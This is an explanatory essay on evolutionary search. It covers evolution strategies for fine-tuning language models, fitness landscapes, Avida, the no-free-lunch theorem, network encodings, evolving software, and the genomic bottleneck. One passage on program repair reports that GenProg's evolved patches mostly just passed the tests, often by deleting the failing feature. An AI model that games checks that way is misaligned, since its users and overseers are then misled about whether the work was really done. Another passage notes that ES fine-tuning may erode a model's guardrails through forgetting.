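So nearly all the movement was a random walk, which hides the part that came from learning. If the useful part were one unit long and perpendicular to the rest, it would lengthen the total by only 0.006 units. The candidates are even further from the starting point than the finished model, because noise of 0.0015 per weight adds up to about 95 units over 4 billion weights. They still answer questions well enough for their scores to be useful. Evidently the model can move a long way in almost any direction and still do the task, as long as the movement is spread thinly over all the weights.

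Hoy and colleagues tested models whose weights lie on the straight line between the ES solution and the GRPO solution. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line, and models in the middle often did as well as those at the ends. The two methods had apparently found the same broad region, though ES had moved much further across it. Thirty candidates are enough because few directions affect the score in a pretrained model, and moving in the others does little harm to performance on the task.

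Good solutions may also be common near pretrained weights. Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola tested this in *Neural Thickets* with a method that uses only one generation. It makes several thousand copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, keeps the 50 that do best on the training questions, and answers new questions by a vote among them. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On a cluster of 200 chips, it brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

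The vote explains part of that success. When Gan and Isola also let the models trained with PPO, GRPO and ES vote over 50 answers, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. Much of the improvement also came from formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, guessing brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong.

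Among Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random weight changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size. A change that helped one task often hurt others, so most of the improved models were specialists. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, some of 1,000 random changes made it better at continuing a straight line. Without training, small random changes barely altered its output. When they trained it only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect at continuing them, so the changes couldn't help.

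Some skills are harder to find. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of 300 random changes per model at several noise levels. Helpful changes were more common for behaviours that a model shows over a wide region of weights. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, the search found no helpful change in any model. ES adds similar noise, so it may struggle with the same behaviours, though it can also combine weak signals from many changes, while random guessing needs a single change that works.

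### What the random walk costs

The wandering does little harm to performance on the task being trained, but it can damage other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained the same model on all four tasks in turn and tested it on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. With ES the score fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, and with GRPO it ended at 78.3%. But on a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points with ES and lost 1.3 with GRPO. In a single run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ES scored 37.4% on Countdown, but only 20.3% after learning the three other tasks. With GRPO, its score rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

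*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem on models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues had found that ES changed the model's output probabilities less than GRPO did in their test on short answers. Hoy and colleagues also saw a smaller change with ES on the first task they trained, but ES caused larger changes on tasks they weren't training at the time. Learning mathematics shifted the chemistry answers by a median KL divergence (a measure of how much output probabilities differ) of 0.31 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO across three runs.

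Qiu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. They didn't test this, and the forgetting results are a reason to doubt it, at least for long training runs.

In the formula for the random walk, the distance shrinks with the square root of the population, so increasing the population from 30 candidates to 1,024 would cut the drift almost sixfold at the same step size. But that would require 34 times as many evaluations, so it is practical only if each evaluation takes much less compute.

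### Low-rank noise

A computer chip can quickly multiply one large weight matrix by many inputs because it loads the matrix once and reuses it. But ordinary ES gives every candidate its own version of every matrix, so the chip spends much of its time loading new numbers. EGGROLL, an algorithm that Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, removes this bottleneck.

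EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A and B, and uses their product as the noise for a weight matrix, instead of drawing separate noise for every entry. In the simplest case, A and B are single columns, a and b, and the noise for the weight in row i and column j is aᵢ × bⱼ, which makes the noise matrix rank-one. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this takes 8,192 random numbers per candidate instead of 16.8 million.

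The arithmetic shrinks too. If W is the shared weight matrix and x is an input, the candidate's output is

Wx + σ × a × (b·x)

The chip computes Wx for all candidates in one efficient batch. The second term takes only one dot product and one scaling. For large networks and large populations, Sarkar and colleagues measured more than a hundredfold speed-up over ordinary ES, and reached up to 91% of the chip's speed when running the unmodified model. The update can have a rank higher than one because it adds up the noise of all the candidates.

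Ege Kaya and Abolfazl Hashemi proved in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that if the score is linear near the current weights, the simpler rank-one noise adds only 0.098% to the variance of the gradient estimate for a matrix of width 4,096. They also constructed a function on which EGGROLL with rank-one noise moves away from the best point, even though that point is still the best after averaging over the noise. This distortion disappears when the function is quadratic and shrinks as σ gets smaller.

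EGGROLL normally tests each noise vector twice, once added and once subtracted, and uses the difference between the scores. Kaya and Hashemi's variant, LOO-ROLL, tests each vector once and compares its score with the average of the other candidates, so it can try twice as many noise vectors with the same number of evaluations. In fourteen fine-tuning settings with equal running time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven and significantly worse in none. On school mathematics problems, it gained 14.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.9 points with a 14-billion-parameter model.

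Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on the same hardware for the same length of time. One chip could process 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO, and a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. RWKV is a recurrent design that leaves more memory free for candidates than a transformer does. On Qwen models, which are transformers, the two methods performed about equally. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model for 12 hours on 32 chips, where GRPO would have run out of memory. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 7% to 33%, but its score on a harder competition rose only from 11% to 13%.

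Low-rank noise makes each evaluation faster without making it more informative. A search that needs a million candidates per step still needs a million.

### Starting from random weights

All the language models above gained their knowledge through gradient training before ES was applied. When Gan and Isola tried their guessing method on networks with random weights, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. ES makes better use of its scores than guessing does, so it can train a network from scratch, but without the advantages of starting from a pretrained model.

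Spiking networks should favour evolution, because their units either fire a pulse or stay silent, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (Patankar and Gowda, 2026) evolved a spiking network of about 150,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits from a camera that records changes in brightness. After 100 generations, EGGROLL reached 79.2% accuracy and ordinary ES 76.2%. Backpropagation reached 94.0% on the same network, even though it used only an approximate gradient, computed with a smooth substitute for the firing rule. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap partly to the small number of generations they could run.

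Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to train a small language model from scratch, which is closer to how companies build large ones. The model had six layers of width 256, stored its weights as 8-bit integers, and learned to predict the next character of a text. They kept the amount of text per step fixed and varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, ES reached 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and random guessing scores 8. A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by plain backpropagation on equally large batches of text, reached 3.58.

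Both scores are poor by the standards of current language models. A population of two did far worse than the large ones, although MeZO (Malladi et al., 2023) fine-tunes language models with two evaluations per step. The largest run also took about 180 times as many chip-hours as the backpropagation run. Sarkar and colleagues see evolving the weights as a way to turn extra computation into a better model when text is scarce. When text is plentiful, an engineer can instead use the extra computation to train a larger network on more text by backpropagation.

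## How the search space decides what can be found

Thirty candidates per step were enough to fine-tune a pretrained language model, while a million per step produced only a poor model when the search started from random weights. Selection worked in much the same way in both cases, but the candidates near the starting point were very different. Biologists describe this difference with the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It gives every genotype a fitness and counts two genotypes as neighbours if a single variation step turns one into the other.

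How long a search takes depends on the fitness landscape, as an example by the biologist Richard Dawkins shows. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* takes this example as its starting point. A monkey types at random on 27 keys until it produces the 28-character phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. If only the complete phrase counts, the monkey needs about 27²⁸ attempts, or 10⁴⁰. If each correct character stays in place once typed, a character takes 27 keystrokes on average and the whole phrase takes 756. The set of possible phrases is the same in both cases, and only the scoring differs.

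### Rugged, neutral and deceptive landscapes

Letter-by-letter scoring makes an easy landscape because a correct letter helps whatever the other letters are. There is one peak, and every step toward it raises fitness. Other landscapes are harder:

- A rugged landscape has several local peaks, meaning genotypes that are fitter than all their neighbours. A search that accepts only improvements stops at the first peak it reaches.
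- A neutral landscape has large regions where changes make no difference to fitness. Selection has nothing to work with there, so the population wanders at random. Scoring only the complete phrase is an extreme case.
- A deceptive landscape has uphill paths that lead away from the best genotype. Suppose a string of 20 binary digits scores one point for each 1, but the string of all 0s scores 21. Nearly every improvement then takes the search further from the best string.

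One answer to deception is novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving in new ways instead of for scoring well.

The standard model of ruggedness is Stuart Kauffman's NK model, which creates local peaks through epistasis. A genotype has N binary digits. Each digit contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own value and on the values of K other digits, and the model draws these amounts at random. Here is an example with N = 3 and K = 1, where each digit interacts with the next one and the third interacts with the first:

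| Genotype | First digit adds | Second digit adds | Third digit adds | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 001 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 010 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The best genotype is 111, but 000 is also a peak. A search that starts at 010 and always moves to the best neighbour goes to 000 and gets stuck. If it had moved to 110, which is slightly worse, the next step would have reached 111. Changing one or two digits of 000 doesn't improve fitness, so only a mutation that flips all three at once can leave the peak. This happens because the effect of changing a digit depends on the other digits. Flipping the first digit from 0 to 1 lowers fitness from 1.8 to 1.3 when the others are 00, and raises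 it from 1.3 to 2.4 when they are 11.

With K = 0 there is no epistasis and only one peak. With K = N − 1, flipping any digit redraws all the contributions, so the fitness of one genotype gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours, which here has a probability of 1/(N + 1). For N = 20, about 50,000 of the roughly one million genotypes are peaks.

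A large number of peaks doesn't always trap a population. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reports that in completely random landscapes with four possible letters per site, uphill steps can reach the average peak from about 53% of all genotypes. NK landscapes with a small K have fewer peaks, but when N is large, uphill paths between distant genotypes almost never exist, because a few interacting digits can block every path.

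Measurements in bacteria are also mixed. In one study, five mutations in an enzyme together greatly increased resistance to an antibiotic. The mutations could arise in 120 different orders, but only 18 of these increased resistance at every step. A larger study of another enzyme found a very rugged landscape, but its high peaks could still be reached from most of the same genotypes. According to *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher expected something like this. He thought that with enough dimensions there may always be some way to increase fitness, while Wright worried about populations getting stuck on low peaks.

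### The Avida experiment

Selection can build a complex ability in stages only if the stages raise fitness. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

Each population had 3,600 programs, all starting as copies of one ancestor that could replicate but do nothing else. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of them blank, and mutations could introduce any of 26 kinds of instruction. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing when a program copied itself, and each copy had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of replication.

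Programs got extra processing time, and so reproduced faster, if they performed logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The two easiest functions doubled a program's speed and EQU multiplied it by 32, but an output with one wrong digit did not increase its speed at all.

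| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested about 21 million genotypes each on average, compared with 12 million when every function earned a reward. They tested more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But 21 million is a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not favor programs that had the parts EQU needs.

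No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The 360 populations in the middle row covered all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population back to its ancestor. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. Blanking any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation had knocked out one of the simpler functions and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so this route required a harmful step.

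Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had biased their experiment by rewarding useful stages, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such stages. That is a good reply about biology, but it helps an engineer less, because an engineer has to know which simpler abilities lead to the desired one. In Avida, the researchers could list every logic function with one or two inputs and set the reward by how many nand operations it takes. No comparable list exists for general intelligence. Competition between evolving populations may supply some of the stages. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes Avida experiments with parasites that infect a host by performing the same function as the host.

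### What selection cannot reach in time

Computer scientists ask how the time to solve a problem grows with its size n. If the time grows as a power of n, such as n², a problem of size 1,000 takes about a million steps. If the time doubles with each unit added to n, a problem of that size takes too many steps to solve in practice.

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, applied this test to the discovery of a new gene function. They assumed a fitness landscape that is flat except in a region around a target sequence. A random DNA sequence matches the target at about a quarter of its positions, and undirected mutation moves sequences toward that level, because a better match has more correct letters to lose. They proved that if every sequence in the region matches the target better than a random one does, the expected search time grows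 exponentially with sequence length.

If matching at least half of a 1,000-letter target counts as success, only about one random sequence in 10⁶⁴ succeeds, whereas bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Running many independent searches doesn't solve the problem unless their number also grows exponentially with the sequence's length, and according to Chatterjee and colleagues, recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to that length. Even a single search that starts a few letters away from success will probably drift away from it.

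They propose that evolution escapes this limit by repeatedly starting close to a solution. Suppose gene duplication keeps producing copies of a 1,000-letter gene that are two letters away from a useful new function. There are 3,000 possible single-letter mutations, so the next two mutations fix both letters with a probability of 2/3,000², or one in 4.5 million. Most copies fail, but with a steady supply, some will succeed. On this account, evolution solves a new problem efficiently if it has already solved a similar one. ES has a similar advantage when it starts from a pretrained language model.

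Their proof relies on the flat landscape, where selection can't help. Selection can also be very slow when there is always a way up. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that with K = 2, finding even a local peak of an NK landscape is among the hardest problems in a class called polynomial local search. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve these problems quickly in every case. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every such landscape, even with recombination and neutral drift. With K = 0 or 1, a computer can find the best genotype quickly.

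Other results by Kaznatcheev do not rely on unproven assumptions. On some NK landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. On some landscapes with a single peak, every genotype can reach the peak in at most n uphill steps, but a population that takes uphill steps at random nearly always needs more than e^(c × n^(1/3)) steps, where c is a constant. Srivastava and colleagues quote Kaznatcheev's 2019 example of a landscape with 120 sites, where a population improving once per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) continues the research on such cases.

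These are worst cases, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that no one knows whether such landscapes are common in nature. Kaznatcheev mentions an experiment in which *E. coli* were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. That fits a landscape whose peak is very far away, but also an ordinary landscape with many small improvements.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a form of learning. In Valiant's model, published in full in 2009, an organism is a function that responds to conditions, and its fitness is how well its responses agree on average with those of an ideal function. The number of variants tested in each generation can grow only polynomially with the problem's size. A class of functions is evolvable if this process always gets close to the ideal within a polynomial number of generations. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008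 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned using a restricted kind of statistical query, which returns how strongly a guess correlates with the right answers but reveals no individual examples.

Parity functions are the classic example of a problem that a search guided only by scores can't solve. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 binary digits, and the task is to say whether a hidden subset of the digits contains an odd number of 1s. Any two subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A candidate that has identified 49 of 50 hidden digits therefore scores 50%, the same as one that has identified none. The scores don't help narrow down the roughly 10³⁰ possible subsets. Someone given slightly more than 100 examples with answers can find the subset by solving a system of equations. Gradient training also struggles with parities, as Shalev-Shwartz,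 Shamir and Shammah showed in 2017, because the gradient is nearly the same for every hidden subset.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known general limit on search. Averaged over all possible fitness functions on a finite set of candidates, every algorithm that never tests the same candidate twice performs equally well. On this average, random guessing does as well as an evolutionary algorithm, and so does an algorithm that always moves toward worse candidates.

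Suppose a search space has three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, which allows eight fitness functions. If A scores 1, four of the eight are still possible. B scores 1 in two of those four, and so does C. Knowing A's score doesn't help predict the other two, so on average no rule for choosing the next candidate beats any other.

Some search methods can still beat guessing on real problems, and the theorem doesn't rule out a general problem-solver. Its average covers all functions, and almost all of them are random tables of scores with no pattern. On a smaller set of problems, the theorem holds only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. Engineers' problems don't have this property. Shuffling the scores of all possible bridges would give a problem in which a tiny change to one bolt often makes a good bridge collapse. The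 string-matching problem OneMax also lacks this property, and even the simplest mutation algorithm solves it vastly faster than guessing.

A search can beat guessing only when the scores of tested candidates provide information about untested ones. Evolutionary algorithms rely on a small change to a good genotype often giving another good one. Whether it does depends partly on the problem and partly on the encoding, which the designer can choose.

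### Encodings and neighbours

The earlier squaring example used binary, where 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so their genotypes differ in all five digits. If the goal is to get as close as possible to 16, 15 is a local peak, because flipping one digit of 01111 gives 14, 13, 11, 7 or 31, which are all further away. In Gray code, another way of writing numbers in 0s and 1s, consecutive numbers always differ in exactly one digit, so the same search can move from 15 to 16 in one step.

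In living things, the encoding is the process that builds an organism from its genes. Many genotypes usually build the same phenotype, and those connected by single mutations form a neutral network. A population can drift across this network without losing fitness, and the new phenotypes it can reach with one mutation depend on where it is in the network. Srivastava and colleagues describe a test by Greenbury and colleagues (2022) on three biologically realistic encodings. These encodings made the fittest phenotype easier to reach by steps that never lower fitness, even when the researchers gave phenotypes random fitness values.

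The same property can work against selection, because phenotypes that many genotypes produce arise far more often. In Schaper and Louis's (2014) simulations of RNA molecules, a common phenotype could take over a population even though a rarer, fitter one was also reachable.

The common phenotypes tend to be simple. Suppose a genotype has 100 binary digits, and a particular shape needs 20 of them set correctly while the other 80 don't matter. Then 2⁸⁰ genotypes build that shape. A shape that needs 30 correct digits has only 2⁷⁰, so random mutation produces the simpler shape about a thousand times as often. Johnston and colleagues (2022) argued that this bias explains why so many biological structures are simple and symmetric, without assuming that selection favoured symmetry. An engineer can use the bias if good solutions are likely to be regular, but it hinders the search if they are irregular.

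Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) found that the history of selection also shapes how well genotypes respond to change. They evolved simulated four-input circuits made of NAND gates. One goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed and the last two also differed, and the other was to detect when at least one pair differed. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution found working circuits with no clear modules. When the goal switched between the two every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate module for each comparison and adapted to each switch within a few generations by rewiring the module that combined them. Switching between goals with no shared parts did not have this effect. The result depends on someone having already divided the goals into reusable parts, so it is easier to apply to logic problems than to intelligence.

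### Networks that grow

The problem of neighbours is particularly awkward for neural networks. Adding a unit usually makes a network worse until selection has adjusted the new weights, and the network may be eliminated from the population before that happens. Two networks can also compute the same thing with their units in a different order, so crossover between them may duplicate one part and leave out another.

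NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, deals with both problems. Its genotype is a list of connections, each with a weight and a number recording when that connection first appeared in the population. The search works as follows:

1. Start with small networks that connect inputs directly to outputs.
2. Mutate weights, and occasionally add a connection or a unit. A new unit splits an existing connection in two, with a weight of 1 going in and the old weight going out, so that the network behaves almost as it did before.
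3. For crossover, line up the two parents' connections by their numbers, so that matching parts meet.
4. Group similar networks into species and let networks compete mainly within their own species, which gives new structures time to improve.

NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations to solve a standard control task, balancing two poles on a moving cart without information about their speed. The best earlier method needed about 170,000. These networks had only a few units. NEAT's genotype lists every connection separately, so it grows with the network.

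HyperNEAT, which Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci published in 2009, keeps the genotype small by evolving a pattern of connection weights rather than each weight separately. It places the units of a large network at points in space and uses NEAT to evolve a small network that takes the coordinates of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Fully connecting a thousand inputs to a thousand outputs requires a million weights, but the small network may have only a few dozen connections. If its output depends only on the distance between units, for instance, the large network has the same local wiring everywhere. One mutation to the small network can change thousands of weights in a coordinated way.

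HyperNEAT's bias toward regular patterns is a drawback on irregular problems. Jeff Clune and colleagues (2011) compared it with encodings that list each weight separately, on problems whose regularity they could adjust. HyperNEAT's advantage grew as the problems became more regular, and it did worse on irregular ones, where it couldn't easily make exceptions to its own patterns. The brain's many repeated structures are an argument for encodings like HyperNEAT, but it is unknown how much of human intelligence depends on exceptions to those patterns.

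### Why random edits break source code

Programs are an attractive genotype for evolving intelligence because a program can in principle describe any learning process, but ordinary source code is a poor one. If one letter in the variable name "total" changes at random, the program refers to a variable that doesn't exist and stops running. The genetic code tolerates changes better, since about a quarter of single-letter changes in a gene leave the protein unchanged. John Koza, the main promoter of genetic programming, acknowledged in 1994 that programmers would doubt his method because of the "brittle, highly non-linear, and perversely unforgiving nature" of programs.

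In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field's best results and concluded that no one had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. By non-trivial he meant a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. One of his examples was a 2017 system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by random characters, and about six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". He also cited a 2009 review by Woodward and Bai, who found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

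Yampolskiy considered several explanations for why we do not evolve software, including incompetent programmers, environments that are too simple and a mistake in Darwin's theory. He settled on a shortage of computation, and added that the space of working programs is very large and made of disconnected points. He argued that if software could not evolve even in principle, the standard account of the origin of species would also be in doubt, since animals are solutions to problems too. This assumes that the space of programs is like the space of genomes. But DNA and its developmental process have been under selection for billions of years, while programming languages were designed for people to use.

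Avida supports this reply. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* explains that Avida's designers built the instruction set so that any sequence of instructions is a valid program, even if it does nothing useful. A commenter in a Peaceful Science forum thread, also titled *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, cited Avida as evidence that evolutionary algorithms can generate complexity when the fitness landscape resembles those in biology. But EQU is a short program that an expert could probably write within Yampolskiy's hour, so Avida doesn't meet his challenge.

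The same commenter blamed the fitness function. A score for a complex program has to cover every way people might use it, and writing that score may be as hard as writing the program. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about operating systems, which might need human users as judges. Program repair has run into this problem. Claire Le Goues and colleagues built GenProg, which evolved patches for existing programs by moving and deleting whole statements. In 2012 they reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Zichao Qi and colleagues later found that most of the patches merely passed the tests, often by deleting the feature that had failed.

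Program repair also showed that code is less fragile when edits change whole statements instead of letters. Eric Schulte and colleagues (2014) copied, deleted and swapped statements in working programs, and more than 30% of the altered programs still passed all their tests. Most random edits still broke something, and many of those that passed probably changed code that the tests never checked.

Yampolskiy expected genetic programming to be a product of artificial intelligence rather than its cause. Large language models can now propose edits that usually leave a program working, which makes it practical to evolve software. This is not evolution from scratch in Yampolskiy's sense, because the models learned from code that people wrote.

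## Evolving a learner instead of a finished mind

The searches described so far mostly looked for something that works as soon as the search ends, such as a set of weights or a program. Natural selection produced human intelligence less directly, since a newborn can't talk or count but learns both within a few years. Turing copied this arrangement in his child machine.

Evolving a learner involves two loops. In the outer loop, evolution searches over designs for a learner. In the inner loop, each design learns during its own run. The genotype only has to describe the learner, which can take far less information than describing what the learner ends up knowing.

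### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ DNA letters. At two bits per letter, it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with roughly 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), which makes about 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so listing which neurons connect to which, without the strengths of the connections, would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

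*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) uses this calculation to argue that a mammal's genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. The exact ratio depends on how the list is encoded. If each neuron connected only to some of its nearest 10,000 cells, each target would take 13 bits, but the list would still be 200,000 times too long for the genome. Very small animals have genomes large enough to hold a wiring diagram. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair takes about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million bits.

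Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can wire a network of any size, as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" does for a grid. Useful rules must also produce a lot of behaviour, because many animals are capable almost from birth. For example, a colt walks within hours, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

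Zador concludes that much of the ability people credit to learning comes from innate wiring. If two species end up equally capable, the one born with 98% of its adult ability will outcompete the one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Learning is useful where the right answer changes from one lifetime to the next. A fruit-eating animal can be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

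Zador also suspects that the bottleneck is useful in itself. Short rules can't memorise details, so they should generalise better. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, which suggests that ours could have grown if a bigger one had helped. This is weak evidence, because a genome's size is a poor guide to how much useful information it contains.

### Compressing a network's wiring

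Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short description can wire a capable network. A task network performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller genomic network generates its weights. Each neuron in the task network has a label made of binary digits. The genomic network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

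To fit the genomic network, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated three steps 500 times:

1. Train the task network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. Give the task network the weights that the genomic network generates.

| Task | Weights in the task network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
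| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On a video game, the network still played very well at birth after about 3,500-fold compression.

The compressed networks started better than a network with random weights but did not learn faster. On the photographs, they followed the same learning curve from a higher starting point. Compression sometimes helped with new problems. A network that started with compressed weights from the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started with all 1.4 million original weights. But weights compressed from the digit task slowed learning to recognise clothing. The bottleneck therefore gave these networks innate ability, though the evidence that it made them better learners is mixed.

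Shuvaev and colleagues used gradients for both loops, because evolution would have been too slow. Their results show that good short descriptions exist, but not that mutation and selection would find them. They also achieved far less than the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain would need. Larger networks may allow more compression, since the length of each neuron's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, and 37 binary digits are enough to label 10¹¹ of them.

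Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found this kind of scaling on a small problem. Their networks compute whether the last n digits of a sequence contain an odd number of 1s, for every n up to a limit. Training the connections between modules directly takes more parameters as the limit rises, but the number stayed nearly constant when a small generator network produced the connections. Hamidi and colleagues also relied on gradients and on a curriculum that started with two digits and added one at a time.

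Evolutionary search has found some wiring rules without gradients. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used evolution strategies to search over connection probabilities between cell types. The resulting spiking networks could do simple computations and control movement without learning.

### How learning turns a needle into a slope

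Learning can also make the outer loop's search easier. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed this with a deliberately extreme example. An organism's neural network has 20 possible connections, each present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 networks. Only one is useful and the rest are equally worthless, so selection can't favor any organism over another until one has all 20 connections right. Blind search needs about a million births to find one.

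Hinton and Nowlan then added learning. Each gene can specify a connection as present, absent or undecided. During its life, the organism repeatedly tries random settings for all its undecided connections and stops if it finds the good network.

Suppose each organism gets 1,000 tries, and that its genes are correct wherever they are decided. With k undecided positions, each try succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ:

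| Undecided positions | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | nearly 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones has an advantage over one with five correct and fifteen undecided. Without learning, both would almost always be worthless. Learning turns the single spike of fitness into a hill that selection can climb. An organism with even one wrong gene still can't succeed, because learning can't change a connection that the genes have already set.

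Learning doesn't reduce the number of guesses needed for the first success. In a population of 1,000 that starts with half of its genes undecided and the rest split evenly between right and wrong, about three organisms (0.75²⁰, or 0.3%) have no wrong genes. Each of those has roughly a one in six chance of finding the good network, so a success should turn up within a few generations. But 1,000 organisms with 1,000 tries each make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are networks. Hinton and Nowlan claim that a learning trial can be almost as useful to the search as a whole new organism, and takes much less time and energy. An engineer benefits in the same way only if a learning trial takes less computation than building and testing a new candidate.

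Learning also helps preserve a good genotype once it appears. In a sexual population without learning, the first perfect genotype mates with a partner that has many wrong genes, and its children almost certainly lose the combination. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that a good genotype has fewer than one good child on average without learning but more than one with it, because children with a few undecided genes can still succeed.

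Over the generations, correct genes replace undecided ones, and abilities that the ancestors had to learn become innate. The last few undecided genes tend to remain, because an organism with three of them needs only eight tries on average, so replacing them gives little advantage.

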